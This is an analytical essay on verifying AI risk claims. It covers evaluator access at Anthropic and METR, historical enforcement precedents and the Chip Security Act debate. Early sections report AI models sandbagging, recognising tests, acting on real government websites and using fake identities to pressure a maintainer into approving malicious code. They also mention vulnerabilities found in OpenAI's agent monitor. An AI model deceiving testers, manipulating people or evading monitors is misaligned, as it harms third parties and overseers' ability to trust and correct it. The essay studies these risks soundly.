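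Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. They have more access than any outside evaluator, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly a measurement problem.

Much of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. If a model already answers 98 percent of the questions correctly, a much better model can score at most two percentage points higher. Two weeks after the assessment, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

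Polling employees is not a reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up a company's research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run, so the whole project speeds up much less.

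Measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control is harder still. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for doing so, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking such claims and more producing new evidence. Her argument seriously challenges the auditing framework, because even an AAL-4 auditor needs a claim precise enough to check.

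Evaluators can draw firmer conclusions when they look for specific faults. One demonstrated way around a monitor proves that the monitor has a flaw, regardless of how good the benchmarks are, though finding some flaws doesn't rule out others. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

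### Models that recognize a test

All model tests rely on the model behaving much as it would in ordinary use. If a model misbehaved in 2 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognized 90 percent of tests and behaved perfectly in those, evaluators would see misbehavior in only 0.2 percent of tests. In 500 tests they would expect one case instead of ten, and more than a third of the time they would see none. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.2 percent without bringing the estimate closer to 2 percent.

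This already seems to affect real assessments. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised the concern that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment results. The same concern applies to Fable 5.2's misalignment score, described earlier. Cotra adds that a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. None of this establishes how much worse the models behave when they think nobody is testing them.

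A model might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors use access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging. Records of ordinary use are another check, since a model is less likely to treat real work as a test. METR's access to company records could help with this, although its assessment of Anthropic's research pace was not designed to measure sandbagging.

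### Tests that need containment

Evaluators often want a test to resemble real work, which may mean giving the model live internet access. In October, Anthropic suspended that access for its internal evaluations after its models acted on real websites. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the models targeted government sites and that Anthropic also planned better monitoring and more frequent reports.

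Outside evaluators have had the same problem. According to Anthropic, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

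Evaluators can make tests safer by running them in a sealed copy of the internet. But if the copied websites are incomplete or never change, a model may more easily recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators may therefore have to give up some realism for safety, at least until they can build better copies.

Evaluators also have to protect what companies give them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up credits for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to several AI companies would be a much more valuable target, and would need security as strong as the companies' own.

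### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR employees joined, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

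Permanent on-site access should let evaluators follow a model through training instead of arriving shortly before its release. They can also examine how staff use the model before release, when they may already be using it to help build its successor.

Money may not be the main constraint. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 400 of them for those five years. By comparison, METR's assessment took about half a person-year.

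Finding people who are both skilled and independent could be harder. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some interest in favorable results. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used the company's models for free. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, which would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

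### Who controls the evidence

METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. But METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of METR's most important findings, but readers have to take much of it on trust because of the redactions.

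Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason not to publish them, but a weaker one for withholding them from a public body that would keep them confidential. The House of Commons committee that oversees business and technology asked for the full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

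Evaluators inside the company also depend on its consent. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, the kind of split that Dean and Larsen want auditors to verify. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

Governments that rely on voluntary access are in a similar position. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing in September. A minister said in a written answer on December 3 that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer did not say which models, or what the institute could do if a company refused.

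The European Commission has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. It can therefore seek access without an invitation, but its evaluators will need better tests than those METR had.

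## Earlier disputes over technical enforcement

Long before anyone proposed evaluating AI models, governments and companies had to decide whether to rely on enforcement technology that nobody had fully tested. The table shows what advocates of the technology promised in four well-documented cases.

| Case | What advocates said was feasible | Who said so | Whom it had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1958 | Detecting secret nuclear tests | Scientists from eight countries | The nuclear powers |
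| Clipper chip, 1993 | Strong encryption that police could still decrypt with a court order | The Clinton administration | Criminals and terrorists |
| DVD copy protection, 1990s | Letting customers play films but not copy them | The entertainment industry | Anyone who owned a player |
| Nuclear safeguards, before 1991 | Confirming that declared nuclear material stayed out of weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States that had promised not to build nuclear weapons |

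### The nuclear test ban

In July and August 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because distant instruments had to distinguish them from earthquakes. The experts had data from only one such explosion, a US test of 1.7 kilotons. The historian Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that they still agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible.

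*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a plan for monitoring a nuclear test ban. A network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships would identify 90 percent of underground events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would investigate the rest, which the experts behind the plan estimated at 20 to 100 a year. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion.

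The agreement soon broke down. After more underground tests in October 1958, American seismologists concluded that the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, could make its signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb.

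When the experts met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over the same measurements. Each side fitted an equation relating an explosion's seismic magnitude to its yield in kilotons. The Americans used all the readings, while the Soviets left out those they considered unreliable.

| | American fit | Soviet fit |
|---|---|---|
| Equation (logarithms to base 10) | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
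| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton test | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The equations nearly agree at 20 kilotons, close to the largest underground test the experts had measured, but diverge at one kiloton, where the experts had the least data. This difference made the Americans' monitoring problem eight times as large.

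The American estimates proved far too pessimistic. In 1959, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the USSR and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero. Seismologists had learned to compare the waves that pass through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. The surface waves are on average more than six times larger for an earthquake than for an explosion of similar magnitude. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Decoupling also proved harder than expected. A US project to build a cavity for a small test was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had cost more than that and construction had not started.

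Thresholds also caused problems. In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the site the USSR later used for most of its tests, the same magnitude corresponded to only about 2.5 kilotons.

These discoveries came too late for the treaty. By early 1963, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three. The right number depended on how much undetected testing each government could tolerate, which seismologists could not determine. Richards and Zavales conclude that whether a detection capability is acceptable is "ultimately a political question". A US panel had estimated in 1962 that the proposed system could detect tests of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock, but that smaller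 tests would still let the USSR study most of the important principles of weapon design. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and more than 1,500 underground tests followed over three decades.

Today's network has about 300 stations. *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations* (Kalau, 2026) reports that the network has never missed a confirmed test. The confirmed tests include North Korea's, which took place between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). This is good evidence that the network detects tests of that size, but weaker evidence that it would detect a concealed test, because North Korea announced its tests and a test that the network missed might never be confirmed.

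A harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, said its instruments had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can identify a test. ThePrint quotes the CTBTO's head as saying that nobody could confidently determine the cause from these data alone. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

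A US official put the magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The equation Richards and Zavales give for the main Soviet site converts that to an explosion of about 5 tonnes with no muffling, about 50 tonnes with the tenfold muffling that a US panel considered likely in 1959, or about 1,600 tonnes with Latter's factor of 300. The equation may not hold for such small explosions or for Chinese rock, but the range shows how much the estimate still depends on decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in September 2026 to imitate a decoupled test. The network can now identify tests a tenth the size of those the 1958 experts hoped to catch, so the dispute is now over whether even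 smaller tests matter.

AI verification also has little early data. The studies that measured power use on a single H200 are in much the same position as the 1958 experts, who had data from only one explosion. FLOP thresholds also resemble the magnitude threshold, since both limit a measurable proxy for the real danger.

However, AI training has a less distinctive physical signature than a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and foreign seismometers can record it without the tester's consent. Training an AI model uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does permitted work on the same chips. The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, so better detectors may only keep pace, whereas a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard as it did in 1958.

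### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device for encrypting telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The NSA's Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted each call and sent an encrypted copy of the call's key with it. Two agencies would each hold part of what police needed to decrypt that copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

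In 1994, Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip's validity check on the locked copy was so weak that a user could forge a copy that passed but was useless to the police. A criminal could therefore use the NSA's strong encryption without giving the police wiretap access. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

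The administration kept pursuing the policy after Blaze found the flaw. In 1996 it offered a revised version that let private companies hold the keys, and it gave up around the end of 1997. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people who had been involved and interviewed 11 of them to find out why. Most gave much of the credit to technology companies, which had argued that foreign customers would not buy products that US agencies could decrypt. None said Blaze's discovery was decisive. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that interviewees may have been protecting their reputations, and two had lobbied for the industry. But the co-chair of the administration's own encryption committee also called industry the biggest factor.

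Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. Key escrow required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T sold a full product based on it, at more than $1,000 per unit, and the government had promised to buy a significant quantity. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page, the FBI had concluded in 1993 that the plan could succeed only if alternatives were illegal. Engineers could have fixed the weak check, but that would not have given customers a reason to buy the chip.

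NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company blog post from August 2025, cites Clipper as a warning against putting remote controls in AI chips. The concern about foreign buyers also applies to AI chips. Days before the post, Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA's technical argument is weaker, because the flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users block government access but did not let intruders listen in.

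The comparison also fits some proposals better than others. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, notes that the bill rules out kill switches and backdoors. Clipper is therefore a closer precedent for Petrie's off-switch than for a location check, which gives no one access to a customer's data. Buyers also have fewer alternatives now. A company that disliked Clipper could use free software instead, but software cannot replace an H100. That gives chipmakers and governments more power to insist on monitoring, at least until a rival sells comparable chips without it.

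### DVD copy protection

Film studios encrypted their DVDs and licensed manufacturers to make players that could decrypt them. According to *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999), each disc carried 400 copies of its decryption key, each locked with a different player key, so that any licensed player could unlock one of them. Anyone who extracted a single player's key could therefore decrypt every disc.

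By November 1999, free programs that removed the copy protection from DVDs were circulating online. The encryption was weak, but Schneier thought stronger encryption would not have helped. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the film and the key are both on a machine the customer controls. Only one person had to work out how to extract them, because everyone else could download that person's program. The studios sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2000) barred the defendants from posting one such program, DeCSS. Schneier had already warned that legal action could not recall copies in circulation.

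An AI chip is also held by the party it is meant to restrain. Schneier conceded that the DVD scheme would work inside secure hardware, but called tamperproof hardware "largely a myth". Giving each AI chip its own key limits the damage if one key is extracted, but an attack on something all the chips share, such as their firmware or a licensing key, could spread as the DVD programs did.

Another difference is that breaking one DVD player gave people unlimited copies of films, whereas breaking a chip's security does not produce more chips. Model weights are much more like films, since one successful theft can supply everyone.

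### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material and facilities that states declared. After the Gulf War, they uncovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons program that these safeguards had missed, as The Conversation recounts. Some of the secret work took place at Al-Tuwaitha, a complex near Baghdad that housed research on two methods of enriching uranium, according to the Middle East Policy Council. In an oral history published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a participant says Iraq showed that inspectors also needed assurance that no undeclared activities were taking place at sites they already knew.

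The postwar inspections in Iraq succeeded under unusually favorable conditions. A UN cease-fire resolution gave inspectors such broad powers that one of them later described "dream conditions for verification". They also had help from governments, which, according to the IAEA's bulletin, held what little information existed about secret sites. Even then, Iraq refused access to some sites and removed equipment from others.

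According to CBRNE Central, the IAEA now checks whether declarations are complete as well as correct, using satellite images, particle samples and intelligence. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol that strengthens inspections, but it is voluntary.

Of the four cases, this one applies most directly to AI chips. Inspectors could correctly count every registered chip while someone trained a forbidden model in a secret data center. Al-Tuwaitha suggests the less obvious danger that registered chips in a declared data center could do undeclared work between or alongside permitted jobs.

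Uranium enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find by sampling long afterward. This method has no equivalent for computation, because an operator can erase the records of a training run. Chip verifiers benefit from the small number of factories that make advanced chips, but this does not help them find chips already sold.

### What precedent can support

Baker (2023) makes the most detailed argument from precedent in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which preceded the six-layer verification study. Baker considers a treaty on large training runs, verified through the chips they use, and concludes that with enough preparation its foreseeable problems would be no harder than those that nuclear treaties overcame. For example, the United States and the USSR told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so governments might also disclose their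 data centers. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. The strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly.

Baker's argument has two weaknesses. It counts a problem as manageable if at least one nuclear system overcame something equally difficult, but an AI treaty would have to overcome all the problems at once. It also depends on preparation that includes developing secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, which is the main unsolved engineering problem. Baker acknowledges that governments are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons.

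Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures. But these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If a system caught all of three attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The count also leaves out any attempt that nobody discovered.

The four cases here cannot be used to estimate how often technical enforcement fails, because they are well known partly for their failures and disputes. A selection that included the iPhone's secure boot, which became much harder to break over time, would look more encouraging. A single case can still disprove a general rule. Iraq shows that accurate checks of declared material are not always enough to catch a cheating state, and the test-ban talks show that experts can be badly wrong about what is detectable, including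 by being too pessimistic. Neither case shows whether a state laboratory could extract the key from a particular chip.

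## How engineering findings become policy claims

Engineers may study whether a laboratory could extract a chip's key, but legislators usually hear the finding as a claim that chip tracking is or isn't feasible. By then the finding may have passed through a company, an advocacy group and a news article. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips, and both sides of the debate had claimed more than the engineering supported.

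### From "can be built" to "should be required"

The usual argument for a technical mandate is that engineers can build the mechanism, so somebody can run it, so the government should require it. A prototype is evidence only for the first claim. The second also assumes that an agency or company has the staff, money and legal authority to operate the mechanism. The third assumes that the people able to refuse it will accept it, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

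Ansari rates remote disablement of chips as a research task technically and as speculative politically. Even if engineers finished the research, an agency would still have to decide which chips to license, guard the keys, and restore any chips it had shut down by mistake. If a million chips renewed their licenses every week and one renewal in 100,000 failed, ten chips whose owners had followed the rules would stop working each week. Better engineering also wouldn't make foreign buyers more willing to accept such a chip.

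AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that supporters of chip tracking sometimes point to iPhones, which their owners can locate and even disable remotely after a theft. The example shows that a mass-produced device can have such a feature. But a phone's owner wants and controls the feature, whereas a governance mechanism would act against the chip's owner.

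Inspections are technically ready but depend on consent. A government that admits inspectors under a treaty exposes its own secrets, whereas a chip seller can make audits a condition of purchase. Inspection is therefore more politically feasible for export controls than for a treaty, even if the inspectors do much the same work. The customer's government could still keep American officials out.

The reverse error is to state a political objection as a technical one. CSIS reports that chipmakers' main concern about the Chip Security Act was strategic risk in foreign markets, not technical cost, yet their trade association publicly called tracking potentially infeasible. Some of its members may have real technical doubts, so this does not prove bad faith. But a legislator who hears only the technical objection will think that a better prototype could settle the matter. If the companies mainly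 fear losing sales, an agreement among chip-producing countries to require the same feature would help more than a better prototype.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on May 8, 2025. The original text (U.S. Senate, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

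The bill did not define "feasible" or specify which attackers a technique had to withstand, so Commerce would have had to decide. But the drafters did expect attackers, and the same section would have required exporters to report attempts to "disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the checks.

The bill also ordered Commerce and the Defense Department to study, within a year, further mechanisms to prevent tampering, verify what a chip is computing, and change how illicitly acquired chips work. For each, they would have assessed the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and any new vulnerabilities. They would also have estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the methods at scale, which the published literature mostly doesn't report. But the bill did not expressly require that estimate for location checks, the one mechanism Commerce had to impose before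 the study was due.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version in March 2026. The table compares it, as Rehman quotes it, with the original.

| Provision | Original, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the initial requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether somebody illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
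| Deadline for the study of further mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| What follows if Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | Commerce must require it within two years | Commerce may require it within two years |
| What exporters must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Also any case where the mechanism fails to rule out diversion |

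If Congress enacted the committee's version in December 2026, the initial requirement would be due by December 2027. Any further mechanism might not become mandatory until December 2030, and Commerce could decide against it. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

The committee's version is easier to comply with because it accepts several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and leaves the choice to Commerce. A data center with no outside connection could use auditors. The Act could therefore become law without any chip running a timing check.

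Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating objects before the auditors arrived. This objection is strong for a treaty, where the evidence might be records of forbidden training, but weaker for smuggling, where the evidence is usually a missing chip. Surprise visits would still be better, but even with advance notice, a company that had sold its chips to a buyer in Shanghai would have to get them back or substitute others with convincing serial numbers.

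The wider reporting rule would make it harder for a smuggler to hide by keeping a chip offline, because staying offline would eventually lead to a report. But it would also produce reports about honest customers whose chips were switched off or had a slow connection.

Supporters and critics of location checks agree that BIS, the export-control agency that would receive these reports, has too few resources. Supporters conclude that it needs automatic checks to help it decide where to look, while critics conclude that it needs more investigators first. Which side is right depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose BIS can visit 500 of 10,000 sites a year, and chips are missing from 100 of them. If it chose sites at random, it would find about five of the 100. If location checks flagged 1,000 sites, including 80 of the 100, and BIS visited only flagged sites, it would find about 40. If a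 stricter timing limit flagged 5,000 sites, including the same 80, BIS would find only about eight.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott's approval was the last the bills' backers needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, the Act was not law and congressional leaders had not released the final text. Faisal describes the Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that Commerce could still choose the method.

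### Supporters' "proven technology"

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* includes the heading "Location Verification Is Proven Technology". Under that heading, it lists as evidence that NVIDIA agrees it can implement software checks, that AI chips already have the necessary security features, that prototypes work on NVIDIA chips, and that chips already transmit temperature and power data.

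All of this supports the claim that NVIDIA could add a timing check without redesigning its chips. It is fair to call the signaling "proven", but not the ability to catch smugglers.

Supporters' best case for chip location checks is that a check meant only to produce leads can be useful at a much lower standard than one that has to prove a rival state's compliance. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* points out that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. Even a basic check would weaken that advantage. GeoComply sells location technology and would benefit from a mandate, but the argument holds whoever supplies the check.

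Supporters add that the alternatives are worse. Without verification, the government can block sales to countries where smuggling is common, which hurts honest buyers there and may push them toward Chinese suppliers. Or it can approve the sales and accept that some of the chips will reach China.

### Critics' "mirage"

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, wrote that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale". Eighteen months later, NVIDIA said its tool covered more than 100,000 chips. The bill had never required real-time tracking, and most of the obstacles Hoefer listed were not technical. Hoefer argued that useful tracking would need vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive verification, which are reasons to doubt that institutions could run the system rather than that engineers could build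 it.

Hoefer also argued that chip owners could route location signals through proxies, and CSIS reports that critics raise the same objection about VPNs and artificial delays. This is a good objection to a system that guesses a chip's location from its internet address, but it doesn't apply to a strict timing check, which counts late replies as failures, unless the proxy also has the chip's key.

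The critics' best argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so location checks need to be paired with rules about customers. NVIDIA has since said it will apply the Commerce Department's rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and Stanciuc reports that it wants Congress to write them into law.

CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may be idle. It also notes that the network of trusted servers the checks would need did not exist when it wrote. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that requiring location features could make chips less secure. NVIDIA evidently considers this risk acceptable for customers who install its software. A legal mandate would be riskier if it put the same code on every exported chip, because one flaw would affect them all.

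The 100,000 chips are good evidence against the claim that nobody could deploy tracking widely, but they don't answer these better objections.

### How claims overstate readiness

One common mistake is to treat a mature component as a mature system. Representative Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available, and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The claim is reasonable for the chips, but a working system also needs landmark servers, a record of where each chip should be, and people to investigate alarms. If the firmware, the servers and the staff each had a 70 percent chance of being ready by a deadline, and the chances were independent, all three would be ready only about a third of the time.

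Because tracking is ready, a harder mechanism can also seem ready. Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up as well, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* called "significantly more technically challenging" than locating them. AI Frontiers similarly notes that securely disabling chips in forbidden places might require more extensive hardware changes. This difference could soon matter in Congress, since Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

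Another mistake is to treat a test with a cooperative owner as a test against an attacker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes timing checks as "secure and widely deployed", but the H100 demonstration did not test their security. In its replies to critics, the group cites GPS as a similar technology that has worked for decades. GPS works very well for users who want to know their location, but a cheap device can fool it.

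People also drop a claim's conditions when they repeat it. The table traces one statement by NVIDIA from a news article through CAIS Action Fund's replies.

| Where the claim appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, reporting NVIDIA's statement | A system to send "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible to develop |
| CAIS Action Fund, in its main text | Software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop" |
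| The same page, in a heading | "Nvidia itself admits feasibility" |
| The same page, in its conclusion | "The technology exists, industry concedes feasibility" |

Telemetry is information that a machine reports about itself. Verification means checking that report when the machine's owner may be lying, which is much harder. The final version of the claim omitted this distinction and the word "limited". It also described something NVIDIA could develop as something that already exists, and treated one company's statement as a concession by an industry whose trade associations were still arguing the opposite.

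Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, simplified the claim further by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Faisal quotes her as saying this would reveal which country each chip goes to. The Act covers only certain advanced chips, and a timing check can't locate a chip that its owner keeps offline.

A best-case estimate can become a fixed deadline in the same way. IAPS had estimated that rolling out location checks could take as little as six months. The original bill required the checks "not later than 180 days" after enactment. Whether or not the drafters relied on that estimate, their deadline left no time for delays.

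### How claims understate readiness

Critics can make a mechanism look less ready by citing the cost or schedule of a different one. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, the firmware update for location checks at under $1 million, and the landmark servers at up to $12.5 million a year. A software check doesn't require a new chip, so the chip-design cost doesn't apply to it, and neither does the warning that major design changes take two to three years.

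Critics can also set a standard that no new mechanism could meet. According to CAIS Action Fund, trade associations said companies must have the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The complaint is justified. A more reasonable condition would be a trial on a few thousand chips, with paid testers trying to move some undetected and a maximum false-alarm rate agreed in advance.

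### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang once said there was no evidence of chip diversion. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

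CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. At that rate, they would take in about 70,000 during the extra half-year in the committee's version of the bill. The delay would add only the chips that the checks would have stopped, or about 7,000 if the checks stopped a tenth of the smuggling.

The plausible range for how many more chips a delay would let through is much wider than this. AI Frontiers reports an estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips for the same year, but says the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the assumptions. If smugglers moved 30,000 chips a year and the checks would stop 5 percent, a six-month delay would let through about 750 chips that the checks would have stopped. If they moved a million and the checks would stop 30 percent, it would let through 150,000. Supporters can't show that a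 delay would do much harm without estimating how well the checks work, and critics say nobody knows that. Waiting would provide that estimate only if somebody used the time to run trials.

Mandates can also push companies to get a technology ready. A chipmaker has little reason to pay for landmark servers or security tests that none of its customers want unless the law sets a deadline for them. Even the prospect of a law may be enough. NVIDIA, which had earlier opposed tighter controls, announced its Fleet Intelligence tool seven months after Cotton introduced the bill. It made the tool compulsory for some foreign customers while Congress was negotiating the final text. The timing suggests that political pressure helped, although NVIDIA also had commercial reasons to develop the tool.

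This argument is strongest when the remaining work is ordinary engineering or the main obstacle is a lack of funding. A deadline can't guarantee that researchers will find a way to make a chip tamper-proof. Companies may also choose the cheapest method the law allows. According to CAIS Action Fund, one way to comply would be for a US-headquartered company to certify that it still controls the chips. If Commerce accepted this widely, the Act would produce more paperwork without bringing timing checks closer to ready for use.

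The best approach is to require checks that already work with cooperative owners while testing them against uncooperative ones. CSIS wants NIST to review feasibility before any mandate. NIST could do much of that review during the year that the committee's version gives Commerce, and Commerce could use the results to decide what to require next. The case for waiting is much stronger for remote disablement, because a mistake could shut down an honest customer's chips and the hardware it needs still requires research.

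### How to report feasibility

A summary that keeps the conditions in a study's findings avoids most of these errors. For example, instead of calling location verification proven, an advocate could write: "Existing H100s can answer timed location checks. Nobody has shown that the checks catch an owner who is trying to evade them. A national system would also need servers, a register of chips and investigators." This is short enough for a press release and still supports a trial or a limited mandate.

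Researchers should name the attacker they assumed in the same sentence as the feasibility verdict, because readers often quote that sentence alone. They should judge technical, organizational and political feasibility separately, and rate a system no higher than its least ready essential part. When they estimate a date, they should give the full range and the event from which they are counting, such as a chipmaker assigning engineers to the work.

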